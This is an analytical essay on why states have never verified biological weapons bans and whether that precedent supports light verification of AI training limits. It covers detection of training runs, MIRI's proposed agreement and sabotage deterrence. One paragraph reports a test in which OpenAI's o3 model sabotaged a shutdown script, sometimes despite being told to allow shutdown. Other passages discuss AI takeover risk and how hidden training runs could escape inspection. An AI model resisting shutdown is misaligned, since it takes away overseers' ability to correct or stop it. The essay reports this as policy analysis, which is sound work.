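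The group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. At its opening, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, pointed out that the Convention still provides no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). Success at this session would not change that, because the draft only proposes that a conference in 2027 set up another group to discuss verification. Inspections, if they ever come, are therefore years away. A United Nations transcript records a Dutch-led compromise on the new group's agenda, which would cover prohibited activities, agents and their quantities, and equipment and means of delivery.

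### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

A civilian laboratory can cause a catastrophe without breaking the Convention. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. The researchers wanted to help prevent a pandemic by learning which mutations health officials should watch for in wild viruses. Critics replied that an altered virus could escape and start a pandemic.

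The restraints that followed were national or voluntary. Flu researchers stopped such experiments for about a year from January 2012. The US government suspended funding for some experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS in 2014, and resumed it in 2017 with a special review of the riskiest proposals. In May 2025 an executive order paused federal funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities, until officials wrote a stricter policy. It also ended American funding for such work in China, Iran and other countries whose oversight the US government considered inadequate.

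A funding rule gives a government some influence over foreign laboratories that want its money, but none over the rest. It also does not show what other governments are paying for. Governments can learn some of this because researchers publish their results, visit one another's laboratories and move between countries. But researchers usually publish after the experiment is over, when any accident would already have happened.

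Governments have sometimes tried to gain access to foreign laboratories, mostly since Covid-19 appeared in Wuhan, near a leading coronavirus research centre. In April 2020 Australia's prime minister, Scott Morrison, suggested giving the World Health Organization powers like those of weapons inspectors. In July 2020 the US National Institutes of Health required an outside inspection of the Wuhan Institute of Virology as one condition for restoring a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, an American group that had worked with the institute. No such inspection took place. An international team convened by the WHO visited the institute for a few hours in early 2021, but it had no investigative powers, and China rejected the WHO's later proposal to audit laboratories in the city.

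Trump has since blamed the pandemic on "reckless experiments overseas", in the same UN speech in which he promised to enforce the Convention. According to The Washington Times (2025), he also accused many countries of continuing extremely risky research into "bio weapons and man-made pathogens". He treated weapons and man-made pathogens as a single problem, but the Convention bans only weapons, so even perfect enforcement would leave a reckless civilian experiment legal.

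Russia has made demands too, although it describes the laboratories it objects to as military. In 2022 it asked the Security Council to investigate American-supported laboratories in Ukraine. Only China voted with it; the United States, Britain and France voted against, and ten members abstained. Sputnik's *俄外长：一系列国家的军事生物活动引发严重质疑* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, again questioned other states' military biology abroad and called for a mechanism under the Convention to assess new science and check relevant research. Cross and Carus regard the Russian allegations as disinformation. A month later Russia and 17 other states asked for a review of the UN secretary-general's mechanism for investigating alleged use of chemical and biological weapons, according to Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026).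 That mechanism applies after a suspected attack and gives nobody a right to examine research in advance.

The one small exception to the general absence of inspections is smallpox. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and Vector in Russia, officially hold the live virus, and WHO teams regularly inspect both for safety. Conditions are unusually favourable because there are two known sites and one virus, and hardly any industry depends on it. Even so, these inspections would not find an undeclared stock elsewhere.

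### Mirror life

Mirror life would be an organism whose molecules are mirror images of those in every known living thing. Many biological molecules have a handedness. Natural proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make some mirror-image proteins and stretches of DNA, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Nobody can yet build a mirror bacterium, which would need a complete working set of such parts.

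In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Science*, in *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, that nobody should try to create mirror bacteria. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules, and might largely fail to detect mirror bacteria. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and most predators would probably struggle to digest them. If mirror bacteria could live on nutrients without handedness, they might spread through soil, water, plants and animals with little to stop them. The group thought that creating them would take at least a decade, and asked funders not to support work aimed at doing so. Several of the scientists, including Adamala, had earlier hoped to create mirror cells themselves.

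Mirror life is the closest example in biology to a technology that is widely believed to be uncontrollable. The scientists who understand it best have said that nobody could contain a mirror cell, and no state has publicly said that it wants one. No government is publicly known to have asked to inspect another's laboratories for this work either. The precedent is weak, however, because nobody can make a mirror cell yet, so an inspector would find little. It will become clear whether a warning and some funding decisions are enough only when an ordinary laboratory could build one.

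Pathogen research is a more troubling case. Hardly any state expects a military advantage from making flu more transmissible in a civilian laboratory, but an accident could kill people in every country. Even after a pandemic that some governments blame on a laboratory, states have not set up routine international inspections, though they have not decided that the risk is small.

### How technology limits inspection

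The physical nature of biotechnology may explain why states do not verify each other's work, regardless of what the weapons are worth. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe make this argument in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), which compares military technologies on two measures to explain why states manage to control some by agreement but not others.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. The lower it is, the more access detection requires. Satellites may be enough to monitor a weapon that looks like nothing else, but if the weapon looks like ordinary equipment, inspectors need to go inside facilities, examine records and question staff.

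Integration is how widely a technology is used across a country's civilian economy and armed forces. Inspectors who examine a highly integrated technology learn about much more than the weapon, including industrial methods and unrelated military work. High integration therefore makes any given amount of access more damaging to the inspected country.

Either difficulty alone can be manageable. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, but few sites have them, so a state can admit inspectors without opening much of its economy. The worst combination is low distinguishability and high integration, which Volpe calls a "dead zone" for arms control. Verification there has to be intrusive and expensive, and might still miss violations. Cross and Carus put biotechnology in this zone.

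Daley illustrates the theory by contrasting biology with missiles in silos. A silo is large, can't be moved and has no civilian use. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the factory around it may contain valuable processes unrelated to weapons.

Some invented numbers show how the two measures combine. Suppose a country has 2,000 plants with suitable fermenters, and one of them makes weapons. Inspectors who visit every plant have a 90 per cent chance of recognising the guilty one, but also wrongly suspect 5 per cent of the innocent ones. They will suspect about 100 innocent plants, and the chance that any particular suspect is guilty is

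0.9 / (0.9 + 100) = 0.9 per cent.

To find the guilty plant, inspectors would have to go back to about 100 innocent companies and demand more access. If the country had only ten such plants, equally skilled inspectors would wrongly suspect an innocent plant in only about four of every ten rounds of inspections, and a suspect would be guilty 67 per cent of the time. Better tests would also help. With 2,000 plants and a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, inspectors would suspect about two innocent plants, and the chance that a suspect was guilty would rise to 31 per cent.

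The theory explains why inspections are a burden, but not how much of that burden a government will accept. A state that feared a decisive attack might open all 2,000 plants to inspectors. Strategic value therefore still matters, because it determines how much verification is worth to the states that would bear the burden.

### Weighing the explanations

The best-supported explanation for restraint is that biological weapons have little military value. Cross and Carus count only about two dozen countries with organised programmes since 1900, and the only large-scale use was Japan's attacks on China during the Second World War. Cross and Carus think the weapons' poor military value explains this record better than moral revulsion does. They think it also made the ban easy to sign, since states readily outlaw weapons that seem useless to them. They suggest that Covid-19 has probably put governments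 off contagious weapons even further by showing how unpredictably a pandemic spreads.

A state may value a weapon highly even if it never uses it. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, yet their owners value them highly. Cross and Carus reply that nuclear weapons work by deterring, and a state can deter only with a weapon it admits to having. The Convention forces owners of biological weapons to hide them. Still, restraint came slowly. By their count, the number of active programmes peaked at ten in the late 1970s, a few years after the Convention came into force. It has since fallen, although the US government said in 2025 that Russia and North Korea had offensive programmes and that it had concerns about Iran and China.

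Nuclear deterrence explains why the United States, Britain and France could do without biological weapons and tolerate some risk that others had them, but not why the Soviet Union built them despite its own vast nuclear arsenal.

Inspectors can sometimes tell weapons work from medicine. After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors had sweeping powers in Iraq, which denied having made biological weapons. By 1995 they had established that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could need, and that summer Iraq admitted to an offensive programme. But this took four years, and Iraq had accepted the inspectors only after losing a war. The case suggests that inspections can expose a large programme if the inspectors have enough access. Small covert programmes are harder to find. Cross and Carus consider intelligence methods largely incapable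 of detecting them, because the research looks so much like civilian science.

Secrecy is the most direct explanation for the protocol's failure in 2001, because the American government named it as a reason. That reason is easy to doubt, since a state that wanted to hide violations would give it too. Commercial secrecy does not always prevent inspection, however. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, international inspectors visit private chemical plants, and the American chemical industry supported the treaty. Chemical inspectors have an easier job than biological inspectors would, because they can look for particular substances and a military stockpile weighs many tonnes. Bacteria multiply, so a state can keep a small sample and grow a stockpile when it wants one.

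Low military value alone does not make states do without inspections. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 bans military bases on a continent with little military value, yet it lets its main members inspect any station there at any time. States accepted this because the stations contain few secrets. Biological weapons also had low military value, but inspections would have exposed far more secrets, and governments did without them.

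The low value placed on biological weapons therefore explains much of the 1972 decision but less of what followed. The United States accepted an unverified treaty because it expected to lose little if others cheated. By 1992 it knew that the Soviet Union had cheated on an enormous scale, and it became much more interested in inspections, as the visits to Russia show. From then on, the main obstacles were the access that inspections would require and the secrets they would expose. Low value still contributed, since a government that saw biological weapons as a mortal danger might have accepted both. Nobody can say exactly how much each factor mattered, but low value alone would not have kept inspectors out for half a century.

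### Relying on low value

The Soviet programme is the main evidence against relying on a weapon's low value to stop states from cheating. Nixon's advisers had good reasons to think that biological weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, but the Soviet leadership, with a similar arsenal, decided otherwise. American officials had judged the temptation to cheat by their own estimate of the weapons' value, but it depended on the Soviet estimate, which they could not see.

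The American example did not reassure Moscow either. Soviet officials who assumed that the United States was cheating had no way to check, so they could stay suspicious through two decades of American compliance. Modest inspections in the 1970s might not have found Biopreparat, but visits to American sites might have weakened one of the arguments for building it.

A defender of light verification can reply that the violation did very little harm outside the Soviet Union. The programme employed tens of thousands of people for decades and gave Moscow no visible advantage. Its known victims were mostly Soviet citizens, and the United States remained secure without inspecting anything. On this view, Washington correctly judged that the weapons had little military value, and its only mistake was expecting Moscow to agree.

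The reply is persuasive when a violation gains the cheater little and any accident stays local. Anthrax does not usually spread between people, so the accident at Sverdlovsk ended after some dozens of deaths. But the same programme also handled smallpox, which had been eradicated by 1980, and countries were ending vaccination against it. If that virus had escaped and spread, the weapon's low military value would not have limited the harm.

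## Whether the biology case applies to AI training

Set out as an argument, the analogy between dangerous biology and AI training has four steps:

1. States have gone half a century without verifying each other's work on dangerous biology.
2. They tolerate this because no state gains from a catastrophe it cannot direct.
3. Uncontrollable AI would be a catastrophe of the same kind.
4. States could therefore tolerate unverified AI training too.

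The history of the Biological Weapons Convention weakens step 2, because secrecy and the difficulty of inspection were major reasons states went without inspections. A defender of step 2 can still make the narrower claim that states can accept having no checks on something nobody can use, whatever else discouraged them from checking. Whether that claim holds for AI depends on how similar AI is to biological weapons.

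People who think superintelligence is uncontrollable also cite biology, but for a different purpose. Barnett and Scher mention the Convention and the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer to show that states have sometimes agreed to give up a destructive technology. They add that the precedent is weaker than they would like. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also cites biological treaties as a partial precedent. It says monitoring and enforcement are still needed because a few reckless governments might not understand the danger.

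### Weapons or hazardous research

The American decision to give up anthrax weapons is weak evidence of how states treat things they cannot direct, because anthrax was easier to aim than a contagious virus. People who build weapons want to harm an enemy, so they prefer a disease they can aim. The Biological Weapons Convention is still the obvious comparison because it is a treaty between rivals, as an AI agreement would be.

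Hazardous civilian research is a closer analogy to AI training. The scientists who made bird flu spread between ferrets were trying to prevent a pandemic. If they had started one, it would have been an accident that no government wanted or could have confined to its enemies. A developer that lost control of an AI would probably also have trained it for its benefits and caused the harm by mistake. In *Regulate or die!*, Honigsbaum (2026) likewise compares the warnings about superintelligence to earlier concerns about gain-of-function experiments.

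This comparison fits better, but it weakens the argument. No treaty limits this research, so a laboratory that does it breaks no international promise. The absence of inspectors shows that governments tolerate the research itself, and the equivalent for AI would be no limit on training at all. Many governments also expect AI to give them power over their rivals, which none expects of a flu experiment.

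AI training combines the accident risk of hazardous research with the strategic stakes of a weapons programme. The closest biological case is the Soviet military's work on smallpox, which went ahead even though the virus is contagious.

Step 3 has a further weakness, because AI and germs are uncontrollable in different senses. A virologist can make an escape less likely, but nobody can train an escaped virus to follow instructions. In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. On this view, whether developers lose control of a model depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong.

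Even some pessimists think humans could succeed in controlling advanced AI. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano, who helped invent the training of AI from human feedback, gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting humans control superintelligence. But he hopes AI systems will find a solution while speeding up AI research. A government that shares this hope might start a secret project expecting to solve the problem along the way. Biological weapons scientists had no comparable prospect of learning to control a contagious disease.

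### Comparing the features

The table compares both biological cases with AI training close to the point where control becomes doubtful.

| Feature | Biological weapons | Hazardous pathogen research | AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness just short of the danger point | Small for most armed forces | Some value for vaccines and surveillance | Very large, both civilian and military |
| Other means of deterrence | Nuclear weapons | Few, since the danger is an accident | Nuclear weapons, unless AI can defeat them |
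| Appearance from outside | Like a vaccine plant | Like any virus laboratory | Like any large data centre |
| Links to the civilian economy | Close | Close | Close, though a separate project might have few |
| Who is harmed by a failure | People nearby, or every country if the agent spreads | Possibly every country | Possibly every country, including the builder |
| Acceptance of the danger | Wide | Wide, though people dispute the benefits | Disputed |

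The analogy is weakest on usefulness. Barnett and Scher observe that the technologies states have given up before often offered little in the short run. They expect AI to bring great economic and military gains before it becomes too dangerous to develop further. A system's value may peak just before control fails, in which case an agreement with any safety margin would require states to give up some of the most valuable systems they could safely own. In a September essay that called for slower progress, Amodei also wrote that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers.

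Mirror life is a more favourable case than AI. Chemists can make mirror-image proteins for use as drugs without getting close to making a living mirror cell, so they lose little by stopping short of the cell. AI may have a partial equivalent. Katzke and Futerman suggest that several narrow systems, each superhuman at one kind of task, might bring economic benefits similar to those of a general one. If so, a ban on general systems would mean giving up less. But a narrow system for cyberattacks or weapons research could still be worth cheating for, and nobody has identified a gap between safe and dangerous AI as clear as the one between a protein and a cell.

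Deterrence also protects less well against cheating on AI training than against cheating on biological weapons. In 1972 the United States could accept the risk of Soviet cheating because it would still have its nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman point out that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage only if it could undermine nuclear retaliation. A state that feared this could not rely on its arsenal once a rival had succeeded. It could threaten to attack data centres and chip factories beforehand, and Katzke and Futerman think fear of such a conflict might be sufficient enforcement. But a state can threaten only a project it has detected, and retaliating against the builder after control of the AI has been lost would achieve nothing.

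The analogy works better on the question of who would be harmed. If a pandemic killed people evenly across the world, about 96 per cent of the victims would live outside the United States. An American government that counted only its own losses would therefore take too many risks with hazardous research. Human extinction caused by AI would remove that gap between national and global interests, because the country that built the AI would be destroyed too. A government that was certain to lose control of superintelligence would have a stronger reason to hold back than it has with a dangerous virus. A smaller failure, such as one that crippled foreign networks but left the builder mostly unharmed, would be more like the pandemic.

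That reason for restraint works only on governments that believe in the danger. Hardly anyone thinks a pandemic virus could be controlled once it escaped, and disputes over gain-of-function research are mostly about whether its benefits justify the risk. AI specialists disagree about the danger itself. Christiano puts the risk of an AI takeover in the next year closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project expects humans to lose control within a couple of years unless AI companies slow down substantially. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind disagrees, partly because Erdil sees only about a 20 per cent chance that AI will surpass every human expert through an intelligence explosion before 2029, a chance Kokotajlo puts above 50 per cent. In the subtitle of *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*,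 Smith (2026) calls for making both sceptics and China "properly scared", which implies that they were not yet.

Some people accept part of the evidence that AI may be hard to control and still want to race. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, describe a 2025 test by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even when the researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. They say that, in layman's terms, AI is developing "a mind of its own", but conclude that the United States must move as quickly as possible. Governments that reasoned this way would be tempted to cheat on an agreement despite knowing about the danger.

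### How visible a superintelligence project would be

Katzke and Futerman apply Vaynman and Volpe's two measures, distinguishability and integration, to AI in general and to superintelligence, and reach opposite conclusions. They expect arms control for AI in general to fail because its civilian and military uses look nearly identical and both will be widespread. But they think a superintelligence project would stand out from most civilian AI development. It would need the largest data centres, whose construction would be visible from satellites, and its energy use, supply chains and researchers' movements would leave further traces. Nothing in the economy would depend on the project until it succeeded. A state could also protect some of its secrets easily, for instance by not running military AI at the sites where it trains new models.

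Dodge and Hochberg consider meaningful verification against an adversary almost impossible. They write that the same model can produce a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, with no change an inspector could see. They do not think limits on chip use or model parameters could work either. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that military AI is probably harder to verify than biology, because software is intangible, develops quickly and often has both civilian and military uses.

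Part of this disagreement comes from comparing different activities. Phishing uses a finished model, whereas Katzke and Futerman discuss creating a new one. An agreement on training requires inspectors to recognise a training run, whatever people later do with the model. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), identified training as the best stage for controlling access to AI through chips, because running a finished model takes much less compute. They argued that controls could work even if some chips got past them, because a cheater has to assemble so many. Biological weapons differ in this respect, because a state can grow a stockpile from a small sample.

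Dodge and Hochberg's own proposal also depends on governments being able to track chips. They want the United States to deny China advanced hardware and access to it through cloud services, which would mean tracking chips without China's help. They admit that some chips get past current controls, citing fraud charges in Singapore over the destination of servers containing restricted chips. Smuggling would weaken an agreement too, because inspectors might never learn of the smuggled chips. But with China's consent, they could at least count the chips at declared sites.

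Daley writes that computing for frontier AI "sits uneasily between" missile silos and biotechnology. A cluster of thousands of chips needs power, cooling and fast connections, so it is fairly easy to find. But the same cluster may serve commercial customers, permitted research, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. An inspector checking that a training run stayed below an agreed size might need records that also reveal how a leading laboratory works or how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power.

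Finding the building may not be enough to detect a forbidden training run. Suppose a country has a million advanced chips, nearly all running finished models for customers, and an agreement forbids the 87-day run on 30,000 chips described earlier. That run would use 3 per cent of the country's chips. The buildings would look the same from a satellite and draw roughly the same power, so an inspector would need information from inside to notice that some chips had switched to training. Katzke and Futerman's claim is stronger for a project that needs a huge new data centre, or for a country with so few chips that the run would occupy most of them.

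Even Daley's middle position may not remain valid for long. Lamberth and Scharre report that the compute needed to reach a given level of image recognition halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. If the compute needed for a dangerous model fell at that rate, a training run that needed 30,000 chips would need only 1,875 three years later. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make a project harder to detect. Daley adds that reasoning models can gain new abilities from extra computation while they are running, without another training run.

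Finished models are even harder to monitor, because they are files that people can copy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), which reviews proposals to borrow from nuclear arms control, notes that releasing a trained model has no direct nuclear parallel and that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material. In these respects, a stolen model is more like a vial of bacteria than a missile. Christiano worries that China could steal a superintelligence while it is being developed, in which case monitoring China's own training runs would not reveal that China had one.

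### What the absence of inspections reveals

With 2026 chips and training methods, large training runs are probably easier to check than biological work, though inspectors would still need some access. If so, the lack of biological inspections is weaker evidence about what states would want for AI.

Suppose that admitting biological inspectors would expose secrets that a government values at 50, and that it refuses even though its rival would admit inspectors in return. The refusal shows only that the government values checking its rival at less than 50. If AI inspections would expose secrets it values at 20, a government that valued either kind of check at 35 would keep inspectors out of its vaccine plants but let them into its data centres. If Dodge and Hochberg are right about how hard AI is to check, and inspections would expose secrets it values at 80, the government would refuse both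 because they would expose too much, even if it thought its rival was strongly tempted to cheat.

The negotiations over a nuclear test ban, which Daley recounts, had a similar result. Seismic instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so verifying a ban on underground tests required on-site inspections. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and Washington wanted seven. The two sides did not agree on a comprehensive ban, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. It had no inspectors because the governments had limited it to tests they could monitor without them, not because they were indifferent to underground tests.

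### Horror and military value

Lamberth and Scharre offer a more general account of when arms control works. States are more willing to restrict a weapon the more horrible it seems (inhumane, indiscriminate or destabilising) and the less military value it has. Whether the restriction succeeds depends on how clear the rule is, whether states can comply with it and verify that others do, and how many countries have to take part.

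Lamberth and Scharre conclude that arms control succeeds most often "for weapons that are not especially valuable". Their main example is the contrast between nuclear and chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical weapons, but states keep them because of their exceptional political value. Most states have renounced chemical weapons, which are less useful.

On this account, doubt about control makes a ban on superintelligence more attractive. An uncontrolled superintelligence would be as indiscriminate as a weapon could be, which makes it more horrible, and doubt about control also reduces its military value. If everyone shared that doubt, superintelligence would be an even better candidate for a ban than biological weapons were. It would look more like nuclear weapons, frightening but too valuable to give up, if everyone were confident it could be controlled.

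Lamberth and Scharre think a weapon can be easier to ban before armed forces rely on it, and none relies on superintelligence yet. They also find that simple, complete bans tend to work better than partial ones. A ban on superintelligence would be less simple than it sounds, because negotiators would have to decide which useful systems to prohibit.

Several Cold War treaties restricted whole classes of missile because it was hard to verify which ones carried nuclear warheads. A cap on compute for AI would similarly use a feature that inspectors can measure as a proxy for one they cannot. Biology offers no equally convenient proxy, because a fermenter of any given size can make either vaccines or weapons.

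These criteria explain why states agree to a ban better than they explain how strictly states verify it. The treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions have no formal inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention has them, although its members gave up a weapon of limited value. It also allows "challenge inspections", which let one member demand an inspection of another, but no member had ever requested one, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). States have verified bans on low-value weapons in very different ways, and the Biological Weapons Convention is only one example.

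### Where the analogy holds

The biological precedent best supports light checks when every capable government believes a system is uncontrollable and the agreement's limit is close to that system, so that crossing the limit would bring little benefit. Governments would then have even more reason for restraint than they do in biology, because the system would harm whoever built it. As of December 2026, neither condition holds. The United States and China have mixed beliefs about whether advanced AI can be controlled, and a cautious agreement would probably set its limit low enough to prohibit some valuable systems.

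The precedent shows that an unverified ban can last. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) counts 189 parties to the Biological Weapons Convention and finds that none has withdrawn, although the United States and Russia accuse each other of violations. But membership is a poor measure of compliance when nobody inspects, because a country can violate the convention without withdrawing, as the Soviet Union did.

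## Why doubt about control can call for stricter verification

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is among the research groups most pessimistic about control. Its researchers propose strict verification, although the argument from control alone would lead them to accept light checks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes monitoring the vast majority of the world's AI chips. It also calls for foreign inspectors on site, interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers.

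### Why pessimists want inspectors

MIRI's researchers accept much of the argument from control. On the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they begin their answer to whether some nations would reject a ban with "Not if they understand the threat." Leaders who expected superintelligence to kill them and their children would gain nothing by rushing to build it. Even North Korea, which defied international law to get nuclear weapons, has not used them against its enemies.

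But some leaders may not understand the threat. The same page gives the example of leaders who see a 95 per cent chance that AI will bring its creator great wealth and power, and a 5 per cent chance that it will kill everyone. MIRI's researchers think these odds are badly wrong, but a leader who believed them might go ahead. With the earlier illustrative figures (a gain of 100, a loss of 300 and a punishment of 20), that leader's temptation to cheat would be 80, and inspectors would need an 80 per cent chance of catching the project in time to deter cheating.

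Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding chips. They therefore reject a system in which states volunteer their chips for monitoring, because even willing participants would not believe each other's declarations.

Scher and colleagues also think a single violation could be fatal. They write that a breakout to superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once", and they compare the danger of one such system to that of a large nuclear war. By contrast, the world has survived failures of nuclear non-proliferation. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has probably kept the number of nuclear powers down, but India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without joining it, and North Korea built them after leaving.

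A developer might also violate the agreement by accident, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. The threat of punishment does little to prevent such mistakes. For this reason, the draft agreement bans work that materially advances towards superintelligence, as well as superintelligence itself, so inspectors would have to watch a wider range of activity.

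Scher and colleagues say that governments need not share their pessimism to support a halt, because even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should be enough. But in the illustrative model, a government that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control is still tempted to cheat unless it thinks losing control would be at least nine times as bad as success would be good. A government might sign because a 10 per cent risk alarmed it, then decide that success was worth the risk. MIRI hopes for a wide coalition, and the wider it is, the more governments of this kind it would contain.

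### A rival who may not share the doubt

Suppose a state thinks that any builder would have a 20 per cent chance of controlling the system. If a rival builds one undetected, the state expects to lose 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 300 = 260, as in the earlier table. The state cannot tell whether the rival is just as doubtful and will not build the system, or is 90 per cent sure of control and will build it unless inspectors deter or stop it.

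| Chance that the rival is confident | Expected loss without checks | Detection needed to deter a confident rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | none |
| 2% | 5 | 75% |
| 10% | 26 | 75% |
| 50% | 130 | 75% |
| 100% | 260 | 75% |

If both states were 90 per cent sure of control, the rival would certainly cheat without checks, and the state would expect to lose 120. A doubtful state that sees a 10 per cent chance of a confident rival expects to lose only 26, so it has less reason to accept inspections and might refuse them if they exposed secrets it valued at 40. But to deter the rival, it would need the same 75 per cent chance of detection as a confident state, because doubt makes cheating rarer but doesn't make the rivals who would still cheat easier to deter.

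Planning for the rival's average belief would be a mistake. If there is a 90 per cent chance that the rival puts the chance of control at 20 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance that it puts it at 90 per cent, the average is 27 per cent. A government that held that average belief would have a temptation of −192 and would not need to be monitored. The danger comes entirely from the unlikely case in which the rival puts the chance of control at 90 per cent.

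Partial verification also achieves less than it seems to. If inspectors had a 50 per cent chance of detecting cheating, the confident rival would not be deterred, because it would still expect to gain 20 by cheating. The inspectors would stop half of its attempts, cutting the state's expected loss from 26 to 13. Raising the chance of detection to just above 75 per cent would deter the rival from cheating and remove the remaining 13. The last 25 percentage points would therefore reduce the expected loss by as much as the first 50.

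These results assume a single rival. If six other states could each build the system, and each independently had a 10 per cent chance of being confident, there would be a 47 per cent chance that at least one was confident. The doubtful state's expected loss from the first system built would then be about 122, slightly more than under shared confidence.

MIRI's researchers would also reject the figure of 300 for losing control, because it treats extinction as only three times as bad as losing to a rival. If the figure were 3,000, a rival that accepted it would be tempted only if it was about 97 per cent sure of control, and few governments would be. But if there is even a 2 per cent chance that the rival is 99 per cent sure, the doubtful state's expected loss is 0.02 × 2,420, or about 48, and deterring such a rival takes a 78 per cent chance of detection. The state is five times less likely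 to face a tempted rival than in the 10 per cent case, but its expected loss is nearly twice as large.

### Beliefs that change

Even sincere agreement about the danger may not last. Suppose two governments sign when each puts its chance of controlling advanced AI at 50 per cent, so neither is tempted to cheat. A few years later, scientists in one country report a promising method of control, and its leaders privately raise their estimate to 90 per cent. The chance of detection needed to deter that government rises from zero to 75 per cent. This change could happen in a single meeting, without anyone abroad knowing.

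Inspections take much longer to arrange. Under MIRI's draft, states would have 120 days after the agreement came into force to find their clusters of chips, register them and move them to declared sites. If the 87-day training run from the earlier examples began the day the agreement came into force, it could finish a month before that deadline. Scher and colleagues estimate that it would take another two to five years to develop chips that can report on their own use securely enough to satisfy a rival. Governments would therefore have to set up strict inspections while everyone still seemed to agree that they were unnecessary, because it would be too late to start once another government showed signs of changing its mind.

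The longer a halt lasts, the more likely a rival is to become confident that it can control advanced AI. If the chance of this is 5 per cent each year, it rises to 40 per cent over ten years and 64 per cent over twenty. Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last for decades. Its main purpose would be to let researchers solve the problem of control, but their success could tempt a government to cheat.

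A government might wrongly believe it has found a way to control advanced AI. Suppose one in ten proposed control methods works, and the available tests pass every working method but also one in five of the others. Out of 100 methods, 10 that work and 18 that don't would pass. A government whose method had passed should be only 36 per cent sure that it worked, but hopeful leaders might assume that it did.

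MIRI's draft offers an open alternative to cheating. States could lift the restrictions once researchers had a several-year record of solving alignment problems and broadly agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. A globally monitored project could then proceed cautiously. A government that believed it had solved alignment could submit its evidence, but it would have to share its lead and wait, which would appeal least to the governments most tempted by a lead.

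A state may also abandon the agreement because it fears that its rival has started to cheat. In the earlier trust calculation, a state that was 70 per cent sure of control would hold back only if it was at least 78 per cent confident that its rival was complying. If it starts out certain that its rival is complying, sees no evidence either way and allows for a 5 per cent chance each year that the rival begins to cheat, its confidence falls below 78 per cent in the fifth year. Under the same assumptions, a state that was 50 per cent sure of control would hold back for about 21 years. Scher and colleagues warn that leaders may end up weighing the risk of a secret foreign project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

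### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that fears a rival's project could threaten to sabotage it, with or without a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this mutual assured AI malfunction in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a state should expect sabotage if any rival considers its project an unacceptable risk, and that this expectation could postpone superintelligence without lengthy negotiations.

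One argument holds that every state has a motive to interfere with others' advanced AI projects, whether or not the AI can be controlled. A builder that keeps control of its system can dominate its rivals, while losing control endangers everyone. The motive grows with doubt about control because an uncontrolled system would do more harm than a controlled one.

The threatened attacks would escalate from covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, to open cyberattacks, then missile strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities. Starting with sabotage gives the other side a chance to back down. Hendrycks and his co-authors also recommend building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

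Doubt about control makes the threat of sabotage more credible but makes mistakes more likely. Suppose sabotage has an even chance of stopping a project, and the attacker loses 50 units to retaliation. A state that expects to lose 120 units from the project should attack only if it is at least 83 per cent sure that the project exists. A state that sees only a 20 per cent chance that the AI can be controlled, and so expects to lose 260 units, should attack once it is 38 per cent sure. Governments that doubted control would therefore attack on weaker evidence and hit more innocent targets. A government with nothing to hide might welcome inspectors, because they could clear it of suspicion before a nervous neighbour attacked.

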